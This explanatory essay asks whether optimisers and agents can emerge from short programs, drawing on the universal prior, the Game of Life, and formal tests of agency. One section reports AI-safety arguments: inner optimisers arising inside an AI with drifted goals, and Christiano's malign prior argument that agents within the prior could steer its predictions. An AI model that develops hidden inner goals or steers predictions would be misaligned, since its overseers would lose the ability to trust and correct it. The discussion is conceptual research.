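# Can a simple mathematical theory explain when optimisation and agency emerge from simple computational processes?

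## Simple programs, large computing power and the question of emergence

Emergence is the appearance of large-scale patterns or behaviour in a system whose parts each follow simple rules. Standard examples include vortices in a planet's atmosphere and the unplanned lanes that pedestrians form on a crowded pavement. Scientists have not agreed on a theory of emergence or a criterion for recognising it (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Computer programs are a good place to look for such a theory because their rules are fully known and anyone can rerun a program from the same starting state and get the same result.

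This report concerns the emergence of goals. Given enough time and memory, a very short program might produce an optimiser, a process that brings about a narrow set of outcomes from a wide range of starting conditions. It might even produce an agent, an optimiser whose behaviour can be understood as choosing actions for their expected consequences. Our own universe is an example if a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, since it began without agents and now contains several billion. A theory would specify which programs produce optimisers or agents, how often, and after how much computation, perhaps only as a probability. Nobody has such a theory, although most of the concepts needed to state the problem are decades old.

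### Programs, their length and their running time

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to answer a question in logic about whether some effective procedure could determine which formulas are derivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that logicians needed a precise notion of "effective procedure" before they could answer this question. A Turing machine has a tape of squares with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one square, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a table that gives, for each combination of state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction in which to move the head, and the state to enter next.

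Turing also showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can run any program when given a description of it. A laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. Universal machines can be very simple. Marvin Minsky found one with 7 states and 4 symbols in 1962, and the encyclopedia article *Universal Turing machine* lists a later one by Yurii Rogozhin that uses only 22 instructions.

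A program's description length is its length in bits when written for a chosen universal machine. A file of a million zeros is a million bits long, but a program that prints it needs only a short loop and the number one million. *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper on training neural networks to approximate ideal prediction, gives the example of a program that generates an endless stream of data, such as a fluid simulation. The length of that program with everything unnecessary removed is the Kolmogorov complexity of the stream.

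A short program can have a long running time, which is the number of steps it takes. A program that counts through every binary number of 100 digits and then stops is only a few lines long, but it has to count to about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion counts a second, that would take about 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Changing 100 to 101 in the program doubles the running time without making the program any longer.

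Some small programs run far longer than a program of the same size that only counts. In the Busy Beaver game, researchers look for the Turing machine of a given size that runs longest from a blank tape before it halts. For machines with five states and two symbols, the maximum is exactly 47,176,870 steps, a result from the collaborative project on the game, cited in bbchallenge's *Graham's number*. The table of such a machine has ten entries of five bits each, so it fits into seven bytes. In August 2024, a contributor named Racheline found a 14-state machine that runs for more steps than Graham's number, which Martin Gardner in 1977 called the largest number ever to appear in a serious mathematical proof. Graham's number has too many digits to fit in the observable universe, but the machine's table takes only 168 bits, or 21 bytes, in the same encoding.

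Programs can be even shorter in binary lambda calculus, a language in which a program consists entirely of functions that act on other functions. *The largest number representable in 64 bits* (Tromp, 2023) gives a 63-bit program in this language that terminates with an output larger than Graham's number. The last 16 bits encode the number two as an instruction to apply a function twice. The other 47 apply that number to itself and to a helper function that treats a number as a count of repetitions, so each huge result becomes the repetition count for a later round. A machine that writes one symbol per step would need more than Graham's number of steps just to write the output on its tape.

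A list of all programs under eight bytes can be described in one sentence, but no physical computer could carry out the computations those programs specify. We therefore can't infer from a program's short length that it does little when it runs.

### Conway's Game of Life

Long running times are no use if the program only counts. What makes the question of emergence a serious one is that very short rules can also produce structure, and the best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells that all update by one fixed local rule. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

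- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

For example, three live cells in a horizontal row become a column after one step and a row again after the next. In the first step, the cell at each end has one live neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive.

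A five-cell pattern called the glider moves across the grid, although nothing in the rule suggests that patterns can move. Every four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along the diagonal, and it continues for ever unless something gets in its way. Richard Guy spotted it in 1969, while Conway's group was tracking the evolution of another small pattern by hand. Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, but Bill Gosper disproved this with a glider gun, a pattern that repeats its own cycle and sends out a new glider each time.

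One can build a computer from guns and gliders. A glider that arrives on schedule represents 1, and a gap in the stream represents 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other. When a gun's steady stream crosses a signal, each glider in the signal removes one from the stream, so the gliders that get through form the inverse of the signal, and the crossing acts as a NOT gate. Other collisions provide the remaining logic gates, and other patterns serve as memory. Enthusiasts have used these parts to build working Turing machines inside Life. The rule is universal, meaning that any program can run on the grid given the right starting pattern.

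Life also takes very few bits to specify. It is one of the two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours. Each such rule consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, nine for dead cells with zero to eight live neighbours and nine for live ones, so a program that can run any of these rules needs only 18 more bits to specify Life. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton, has a table of eight bits, and Matthew Cook proved that it is also universal, given a suitable repeating background.

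Life is universal, which means it can run any program if someone chooses the right starting pattern. This does not tell us what will emerge when nobody chooses the pattern. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the state of every cell on an infinite grid. Every finite pattern then occurs somewhere with probability one, but a given arrangement of n cells occupies only about one position in 2^n. A glider with a ring of dead cells around it is a block of 25 cells, so each particular version should initially appear at about one position in 33 million. A computer made of a million cells would appear at about one position in 2^1,000,000, probably amid debris that would wreck it within a few steps.

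Gliders are much more common than the calculation suggests, because they form on their own as the random debris settles. It is an open question whether anything similar is true of patterns that pursue goals.

### The universal prior

How often programs produce agents depends on how much weight each program gets. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many programs. Prediction also requires unequal weights, but for a different reason. In a passage on David Hume, *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that if every possible future were equally likely, past data would be no guide to the future. A learner therefore has to start by giving some hypotheses more weight than others.

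Ray Solomonoff proposed a weighting in 1964 that favours short programs. The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits. For a universal machine U and a string x, it is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum leaves out any program that merely extends a shorter one already in it. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. An equivalent picture is to feed the machine coin tosses as its program: M(x) is then the chance that the output starts with x.

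For example, suppose only three programs on a toy machine produce output that begins 0101. Program A is 4 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. Programs B and C are each 7 bits long, and after 0101, B outputs 0 and C outputs 1. Then M(0101) = 1/16 + 1/128 + 1/128 = 10/128. Programs A and B, which both continue with 0, contribute 9/128 of this total, so the next bit is predicted to be 0 with probability 90%.

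The formula for the universal prior does not include running time, so a seven-byte program that runs for a trillion years gets the same weight as a seven-byte program that stops at once. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the intuitive idea of simplicity, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data instead. For anyone interested in emergence, the universal prior is worth studying precisely because it ignores running time, although this also means that no computer can calculate it exactly.

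The other weakness is that a program's length depends on the chosen machine. If program A in the toy example takes 7 bits on a second machine and program C takes 4, the same formula and data give a 20% probability that the next bit is 0, down from 90%. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of some fixed length c, so changing machines alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that when the universal prior predicts a computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of machine therefore matters little once there is enough data.

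That defence helps least with the question of emergence. The question is about the prior itself, so there are no data to outweigh the constant, and an extra 300 bits for translation can divide a program's weight by 2^300. One could build a universal machine on which the single bit 1 starts a simulation of the Earth, while every other program begins with 0. On that machine, at least half of all the weight belongs to a program with agents in it. The machine is contrived, but it meets the definition, and it is hard to say what is wrong with it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes the choice of machine as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) considers it the main philosophical problem for priors of this kind. He would like a language that matches the real divisions in nature, but nobody knows that language, and without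 it the choice is arbitrary.

Even Life is simple only relative to some models of computation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, remarked in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that Life would be "an extremely unnatural physics" for a prior built on Turing machines. A Turing machine has one head on a tape, which has to move back and forth to update a two-dimensional grid. The same rule takes very little to specify on a machine made of cells.

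### Where the question comes from

For over twenty years, people who worry about advanced AI have discussed the idea that optimisation might produce new optimisers. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a version of it to a message that Wei Dai posted to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its best-known form in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably in 2016. He wrote that a dynamic system under enough optimisation pressure can turn into an optimiser itself.

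Yudkowsky's example is natural selection. For billions of years, selection favoured DNA that built organisms good at copying that DNA. In one lineage, the DNA came to specify brains that could plan. At first, the goals of those brains served reproduction well enough for selection to keep them. Then people began to make and share ideas, their abilities grew much faster than genes could change, and their goals became less closely tied to reproduction. *AI systems as Optimization daemons*, by the blogger asksathvik, gives contraception as an example of how far those goals have moved from reproduction. Yudkowsky called an optimiser of this sort a "daemon" of the process that produced it. According to LessWrong's *Mesa optimization*, later writers prefer "mesa-optimiser". A plainer name is "inner optimiser".

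Yudkowsky was concerned that the same thing could happen inside an artificial intelligence, and listed conditions that would prevent it. Two of them amount to a rough theory of emergence. No inner optimiser will appear if the optimisation pressure is too weak, or if the space of candidate solutions is too restricted to contain one. For example, Yudkowsky guessed that a three-layer network with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably be safe however hard it was optimised. Yudkowsky did not calculate how much pressure, or how general a space, an inner optimiser would need. We cannot estimate these thresholds from human evolution, because it is a single case, and one we were bound to observe, since we could not exist in a history that produced no observers.

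*What does the universal prior actually look like?*, a 2016 post on Christiano's blog Ordinary Ideas, reaches a similar conclusion from the universal prior, but without an outside process that applies pressure. If a large universe with simple laws runs for a very long time, life with preferences will quite likely appear somewhere in it and spread. The program only has to contain the laws and a rule for reading bits out of the universe, so its description is short and its weight in the prior is high. Christiano went on to argue that such agents could then steer the prior's predictions, which is now known as the malign prior argument. In the discussion of a later post, *Open question*, Christiano attributed the problem to "too much compute".

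Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably implement universes hospitable to life. This is a guess based on intuition about how rich small machines can be, and nobody has exhibited such a machine. The Busy Beaver result shows that any five-state, two-symbol machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts does so within about 47 million steps, too few for a history like the Earth's. A machine that small could therefore host life only if it ran forever, used more symbols or tapes, or took in random bits as it ran. The result doesn't rule out Christiano's guess, which specifies only the number of states. Years later, Christiano called the original post "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story about a civilisation discovering that its physics is a 22-state Turing machine.

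### The question in exact form

Both lines of thought are about the same quantity. Let C be a class of programs, and let w(p) be the weight of program p, with all the weights adding up to one. Allow each program T steps and S bits of memory. Let A(p, T, S) equal 1 if an agent appears at some point in the run of p within that budget, and 0 if none does. The probability that an agent appears is

$$P(T,S)=\sum_{p\in C}w(p)\,A(p,T,S)$$

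Every run here is deterministic, so A is either 0 or 1, and the probability comes entirely from the draw of the program. A larger budget can raise P but never lower it. If the weights follow the universal prior, a single agent-producing program of length ℓ guarantees that P is at least 2^−ℓ once the budget covers its run. For a program of 100 bits, this bound is about 8 × 10^−31. The class also includes programs that spell out a finished agent bit by bit, but the weight of such a program is negligible if it is a billion bits long. The size of P therefore depends almost entirely on whether much shorter programs can produce agents without having one written into them.

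Christiano considers every program for a universal machine, with each extra bit halving a program's weight and no limit on the computing budget. Yudkowsky considers a space of candidate solutions, where the search itself gives more weight to those that score well. A random start in the Game of Life gives equal weight to every starting grid of a given size. The total weight of the programs, solutions or grids that produce agents could differ greatly between the three cases, and it is undefined until someone specifies what counts as an agent.

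## How to tell an optimiser or an agent from other processes

A theory of emergence needs a test for optimisers and agents that doesn't rely on a designer's explanation, because nobody can tell us what a pattern in a cellular automaton is for, or whether it is for anything. Researchers have proposed tests based on what a process achieves, how it recovers from disturbance, which description of it works best, and how it would respond if the world worked differently. These tests give different results even for simple things, as five examples show: a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, a glider, a bacterium, and a lookup table that plays chess by storing one move for every position.

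### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed to measure an optimiser by the smallness of the target it hits. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by some preference. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divide by the total, and take the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as }x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

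An outcome in the best 1/1024 of outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1024 is 2^10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the score uses the probability of doing at least this well with no optimiser at work, instead of the fraction of outcomes.

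We have to choose the preference and the default ourselves, because a running program doesn't come with either. If 30 coin flips produce some irregular sequence, a preference that ranks exactly that sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to treat the preference as a hypothesis. Stating what the optimiser wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what we observe by more than the length of the statement, and there must be no better description that leaves out wants. For example, we don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if it always does, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps, as when we expect a strong chess player to win but can't guess their next move.

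The default causes more trouble, and one reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right one is nearly the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one scores very differently in the two places. The reader also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. Yudkowsky had already accepted part of this point in 2008, when another reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many. The formula measures how improbable a result is, which is separate from how difficult the search was.

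A high score can also be weak evidence for an optimiser, because its strength depends on how probable the outcome would be with an optimiser compared with how probable it would be without one. If every optimiser that could be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

Ranking outcomes also discards the size of the differences between them. Second place out of three scores the same whether it is almost as good as first or barely better than last. A utility function keeps this information by assigning each outcome a number. But doubling all the numbers, or adding ten to each, doesn't change which choices are best, so it shouldn't change the score either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews candidate measures without finding a satisfactory one. One, built on work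 by John Wentworth, fails this requirement because doubling the utilities doubles the score in bits. Another measures utility upwards from the worst outcome, so adding a terrible outcome that never occurs changes the score.

### Basins of attraction

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by how a whole system changes over time, without using a preference ordering. An optimising system tends to evolve from a large set of configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

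Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next step begins to correct the change, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. Flint includes every possible value of x in the basin, which is too broad. A negative guess can end at minus the square root of two, and with the step size in the essay's code, a guess above about 22.4 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last. The basin is still far larger than the target.

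The Game of Life has a smaller example. Four live cells in a two-by-two square form a block, which never changes. If we delete any one of the cells, it comes back at the next step because the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours, but if we delete two, the other two die. So the block has a basin of attraction and can recover from some damage, although few people would call it an agent.

Flint grades optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is the number and size of the disturbances that the system can absorb. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not after someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with the barrier. Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part that it optimises. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic, while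 a growing tree is not. Retargetability is how easily the system can be given a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase to another shelf, but no microscopic change will make the ball roll to a new destination.

This approach suits cellular automata, since a researcher can flip cells and watch what happens. Its weakness is that convergence happens too easily. In Life, many different grids lead to the same next grid. Any two isolated live cells always vanish, for example, so in a weak sense they "seek" the empty grid. Flint accepts such cases and places them at the bottom of a scale. The definition is also broader than agency, since Flint counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper on causal tests, adds that the definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and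 which is its environment.

### Tests by best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished agents from other things by how we can best predict them. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to a thing's parts. In the intentional stance, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and work out what a rational agent with them would do. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For an animal looking for food, the intentional stance usually gives better predictions with less work.

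Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by the goal it pursues, leaving its actions to follow from that goal. An observer starts with equal odds on the two kinds of description and updates on the system's outputs y, given its inputs x:

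$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and M_d is the probability averaged over all the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, with an allowance for mistakes. The devices were reaction tables that set the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell in front. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion possible tables without randomness. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It also favoured an agent, by nearly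 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no reaction table explained the trip well either.

Two other runs show how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation won when the hypothesised agents had fixed goals, but the agent explanation won easily when they could change goals. In the other, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. The result was 92% in favour of a device, even though neither kind of description fitted, because the formula has no third option.

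The universal prior limits how much evidence for agency the ideal version of the test can give. Suppose the devices are all computable input-output rules, weighted by that prior. Some of these rules contain a planner, a general program that takes a goal and computes the best action. A device made of the planner plus a goal behaves exactly as the agent does. So however long we watch, the evidence for the agent description over the device description can never much exceed the length of the planner. If the planner takes 300 bits on one universal machine and 30 on another, switching from the first to the second lowers the limit from about 300 bits to about 30.

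Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time, as Schmidhuber's alternative to the universal prior does. But this penalises devices for the computation that planning takes without penalising agents for it, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, for example, weighting a goal of length ℓ by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The factor of two does not follow from their argument.

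Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the machine instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues about a hidden state, acts, and collects rewards that depend on the hidden state and the action. To interpret a machine as solving one, we need a map from each internal state of the machine to a belief about the hidden state, and two conditions must hold:

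- when the machine receives an input and changes state, the belief must change as Bayes' theorem requires;
- the machine's output must be the best action for its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each of its two possible inputs updates the number by a different formula. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The number behaves exactly like the probability of one hidden state in a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978, and the outputs are the optimal actions for that problem, even though the machine can be fully described without mentioning beliefs.

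The hidden state and the rewards are part of the interpretation, so the hidden state need not exist and the machine never receives the rewards. A machine can pass with false beliefs, provided they are consistent with one another. It fails if its belief updates are only approximate, so probably no living thing passes.

### The objection that everything maximises something

Consistency is a very weak requirement. Suppose a thermostat heats when its last reading was "cold" and does nothing when it was "warm". If the hidden state is the reading, the thermostat is taken to be certain of it, and the reward is given for heating when the reading is cold and idling when it is warm, then both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions hold. Any device that reacts only to its latest input can meet them in the same way, with a reward for whatever it does.

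McGregor, timorl and Virgo proved a general version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They pair a system with an imagined environment that sometimes signals success, and they call the system optimal if no other behaviour has a higher probability of success. For every deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which it is the only optimal one. In this environment, success remains possible until the system first departs from that behaviour, and is impossible from then on. Random behaviour can also be optimal, but never uniquely, because each of the deterministic behaviours it mixes would do equally well.

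McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem for recognising agents by special features of their behaviour. It applies to every pattern in a deterministic cellular automaton, if we can say what the pattern's inputs and outputs are. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, relies only on behaviour that an outsider could observe.

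Requiring the imagined beliefs to be consistent over time doesn't help distinguish agents from other processes. If a behaviour is optimal for one environment now, then after the next input and action it is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' theorem, with the extra assumption that success has not happened yet. The exceptions arise when the system has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits will explain why some goals are worth attributing and others are not, but their framework does not yet rank one attribution above another.

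The usual reply is that a goal counts only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that makes the trade explicit. Call the system's behaviour π, and let U be a utility function with description length K(U). Draw other behaviours π′ at random from some distribution ξ, and find the probability that one of them does at least as well by U. Then

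$$\text{agency}(\pi)=\max_U\Big[-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big(\pi'\text{ does at least as well as }\pi\text{ by }U\big)-K(U)\Big]$$

where "does as well" compares expected utilities over a range of possible environments. The first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to behaviours, and the second is the price of stating the goal. If a goal takes 40 bits to state and only one random behaviour in 2^100 achieves as much, the score is 60 bits.

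Suppose that a system makes 100 yes-or-no choices and that ξ is a fair coin toss for each. A utility function that rates everything as equal takes very few bits to state, but every behaviour does equally well by it, so it scores nothing. If the choices follow no pattern, the function that rewards exactly those choices picks out one behaviour in 2^100, but stating it takes about 100 bits, so its score is also about zero. The trivial goals of the no-go theorem therefore exist, but the measure gives them almost no credit.

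The choice of ξ, the distribution from which random behaviours are drawn, remains a problem. If ξ is uniform, saying yes 100 times has probability 2^−100. The goal "say yes" takes perhaps 10 bits to state, so the score is about 90 bits, and Yudkowsky's always-heads coin counts as a strong agent. Using the universal prior as ξ avoids this result, because it makes "always yes" a common behaviour with a low score. But under that prior, any behaviour whose shortest program is n bits long has probability at least 2^−n, so its score can never exceed n bits.

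This limit matters for emergence because an agent that arises inside a short program has a short description, made up of the program, the agent's location in the program's history, and a rule for reading the agent's inputs and outputs. If these take 100, 300 and 200 bits, the agent can score at most about 600 bits for any goal, even if it is far more capable than any human. A theory that used this measure with a threshold of 1,000 bits would exclude every such agent by definition. A version of ξ that also penalises running time would raise the limit, because a behaviour that takes a trillion steps to compute would then be rarer.

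### Causal tests

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe. If we only watch what it does, we can't distinguish it from a device that someone or something put there to stop the water. The difference appears if the pipe gets wider, because the rock doesn't adjust to keep it blocked.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that had had time to learn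 this would go left. If the mouse slipped three times out of four, its best choice would be to set off away from the side where the cheese usually is.

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal diagram a second variable that represents the rule it follows. An experimenter changes one rule, holds the others fixed, and checks whether any other rule changes. The mouse's rule for choosing a direction responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is placed. To find out which response reveals the mouse's goal, the experimenter cuts each variable's effects on the variables it influences. The response to the ice disappears when the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The response to where the cheese is placed remains, so getting the cheese is the goal.

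The test also works when there is too little behaviour to compress. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, no goal can describe its behaviour in fewer bits than the behaviour itself. Kenton and colleagues raise this as one of two objections to Orseau and colleagues. The other, illustrated by the rock in the pipe, is that a description of what a system did isn't enough to tell a purpose from an accident.

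The drawback is that somebody has to experiment on the rules of the system's world and give the system a chance to detect the change. This is possible but awkward in a simulation. If we change the update rule of Life, we also change what every pattern is made of, so a glider can't adapt because it no longer exists. A fairer experiment keeps the rule and changes the surroundings, for instance by putting an obstacle where a pattern's action used to have a useful effect.

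### Five hard cases

The table applies the four kinds of test to the five cases. The bit scores are calculated from invented but plausible numbers. Each score measures the outcome against a default in which every alternative is equally likely, unless the table gives another default.

| Case | Optimisation power | Basin and recovery | Best explanation | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 10 bits for ending in the lowest of 1,024 equal patches | Yes, after changes of position or speed | Device | Fails |
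| Thermostat | 5 bits for keeping a room within one degree of a 32-degree range | Yes, within the heater's capacity | Borderline | Fails alone, passes with its designers |
| Glider | 25 bits for one exact pattern in an area of 25 cells | Poor | Device | Fails |
| Chess table | 20 bits a game, if random play would win one in about a million | Yes for the board, no for the table itself | Agent | Fails alone, passes with its makers |
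| Bacterium | 6 bits for reaching the richest 1/64 of a dish | Yes | Borderline for swimming, agent for its whole way of life | Mostly fails alone, passes with its lineage |

The ball and the glider score well in the first column only because of the default. If the default includes gravity, the ball is already expected to reach the bottom, so it scores zero. If the default includes a glider nearby four steps earlier, the glider's score also falls from 25 bits to zero. For a program with a known rule, a sensible default is therefore what the rule usually produces from a random start, so that the score measures something beyond the rule's ordinary effects.

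Flint's definition treats the ball, which returns after a push, very differently from the glider, which does not repair itself. In its most familiar form, a glider has three live cells in a row, a fourth above the right-hand end, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. If the top cell is deleted, the rest turns into a beehive, a ring of six cells that never moves, within three steps. Random debris does produce gliders, so there is a basin of a kind, but a glider is fragile once formed. It also does not steer, so it runs into any block in its path.

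Anyone who wants to interpret a glider as an agent must also decide which cells belong to it. Its live cells change at every step, and the dead cells around it are just as necessary to its motion. Biehl and Virgo cite Randall Beer's 2014 study of the glider as a step towards drawing such boundaries in cellular automata.

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline because "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" is about as long a description as "keep the room close to the setting". Using the causal test, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, whereas the designers would have wired the thermostat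 differently if they had known. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

Explanatory and causal tests differ most on the chess table. Listing its entries would take an astronomical number of bits, while "it tries to win at chess" takes very few. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead: it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal is easy to state. The difference in length shrinks if the devices include every short program, since a program that searches the game tree could generate the table. The table also passes Biehl and Virgo's test with winning as the reward, but only if it plays perfectly. If it contains a single weak move, it needs a more contrived reward to pass.

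If the rules were changed so that checkmate lost the game, the table would still deliver checkmate, so it fails the causal test. Whether good behaviour of this kind requires a planner inside the system is a separate question for the theorems on selection.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar does not seem much more complicated than a thermostat. Roughly, it keeps going while the sugar concentration rises and changes direction when the concentration falls. For swimming alone, the reaction is about as simple to state as the goal. The goal description becomes the simpler one as we add other behaviour, such as feeding, repair and division, because the single goal of leaving descendants covers many reactions that a description of the bacterium as a device has to list separately. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, although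 its definition is weak enough to accept any goal.

Suppose that sugar becomes a sign of poison. An individual bacterium will mostly keep swimming towards it, but over many generations the variants that swim away will leave more descendants. The lineage adapts the bacterium's behaviour, much as the designers would adapt the thermostat's. By the causal criterion, an evolving population inside a program can therefore count as an agent before any of its members does.

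In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader pointed out that gradient descent would also be an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues, and another replied that this is far from the ordinary use of the word. The second reader preferred to reserve "agent" for systems that weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. Such a system needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, because otherwise it can't choose between a larger chance of a fair result and a smaller chance of an excellent one. An optimiser that only moves up a ranking doesn't need this measure. By that standard, the bacterium's lineage is an optimiser, and whether the bacterium is an agent depends on whether anything in it weighs uncertain outcomes.

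### Agency and the observer's frame

Anyone who applies one of these tests must first choose a default, a boundary, a list of goals or a set of causal variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test could avoid such choices. They use a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

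The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on where we draw it. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person feels their way with a stick, and we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The source of action can depend on the variables we choose. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure can find an agent with one set of causal variables and none with another. Whether a system has goals depends on a rule for excluding trivial ones. Without such a rule, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has, in a sense, the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A table that lists a move for every chess position seems to adapt because its moves vary with the position, but it also seems to follow a fixed rule because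 it always plays the same move in a given position.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They have no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof of the main claim. Their examples show that a verdict can change with the frame, but not that all frames are equally good, so they go further than their evidence when they call the choices arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but physics has exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, so physicists in different frames agree about what will happen. Nobody has found such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues do mention one possible standard, taken from Dennett, of preferring frames that predict or explain more.

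The problem is extreme in a simulated world, because it may contain no observers to suggest a natural frame. A region of 1,000 cells contains 2^1000 subsets, and each is a possible boundary. A researcher who searches long enough will find one that, by luck, seems to enclose a purposeful system. Researchers can correct for this by penalising the boundary for its complexity, as Kosoy's measure does for the goal. An irregular set of cells can take up to 1,000 bits to describe, while a square of a given size and position takes a few dozen at most. A score that is still high after both penalties is hard to dismiss as a product of the search.

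These description lengths, like all others, depend on the choice of universal machine. If translating between two machines takes 300 bits, a process that scores 50 bits on one may score zero on the other, but a process that scores 5,000 bits on one will still score thousands on the other.

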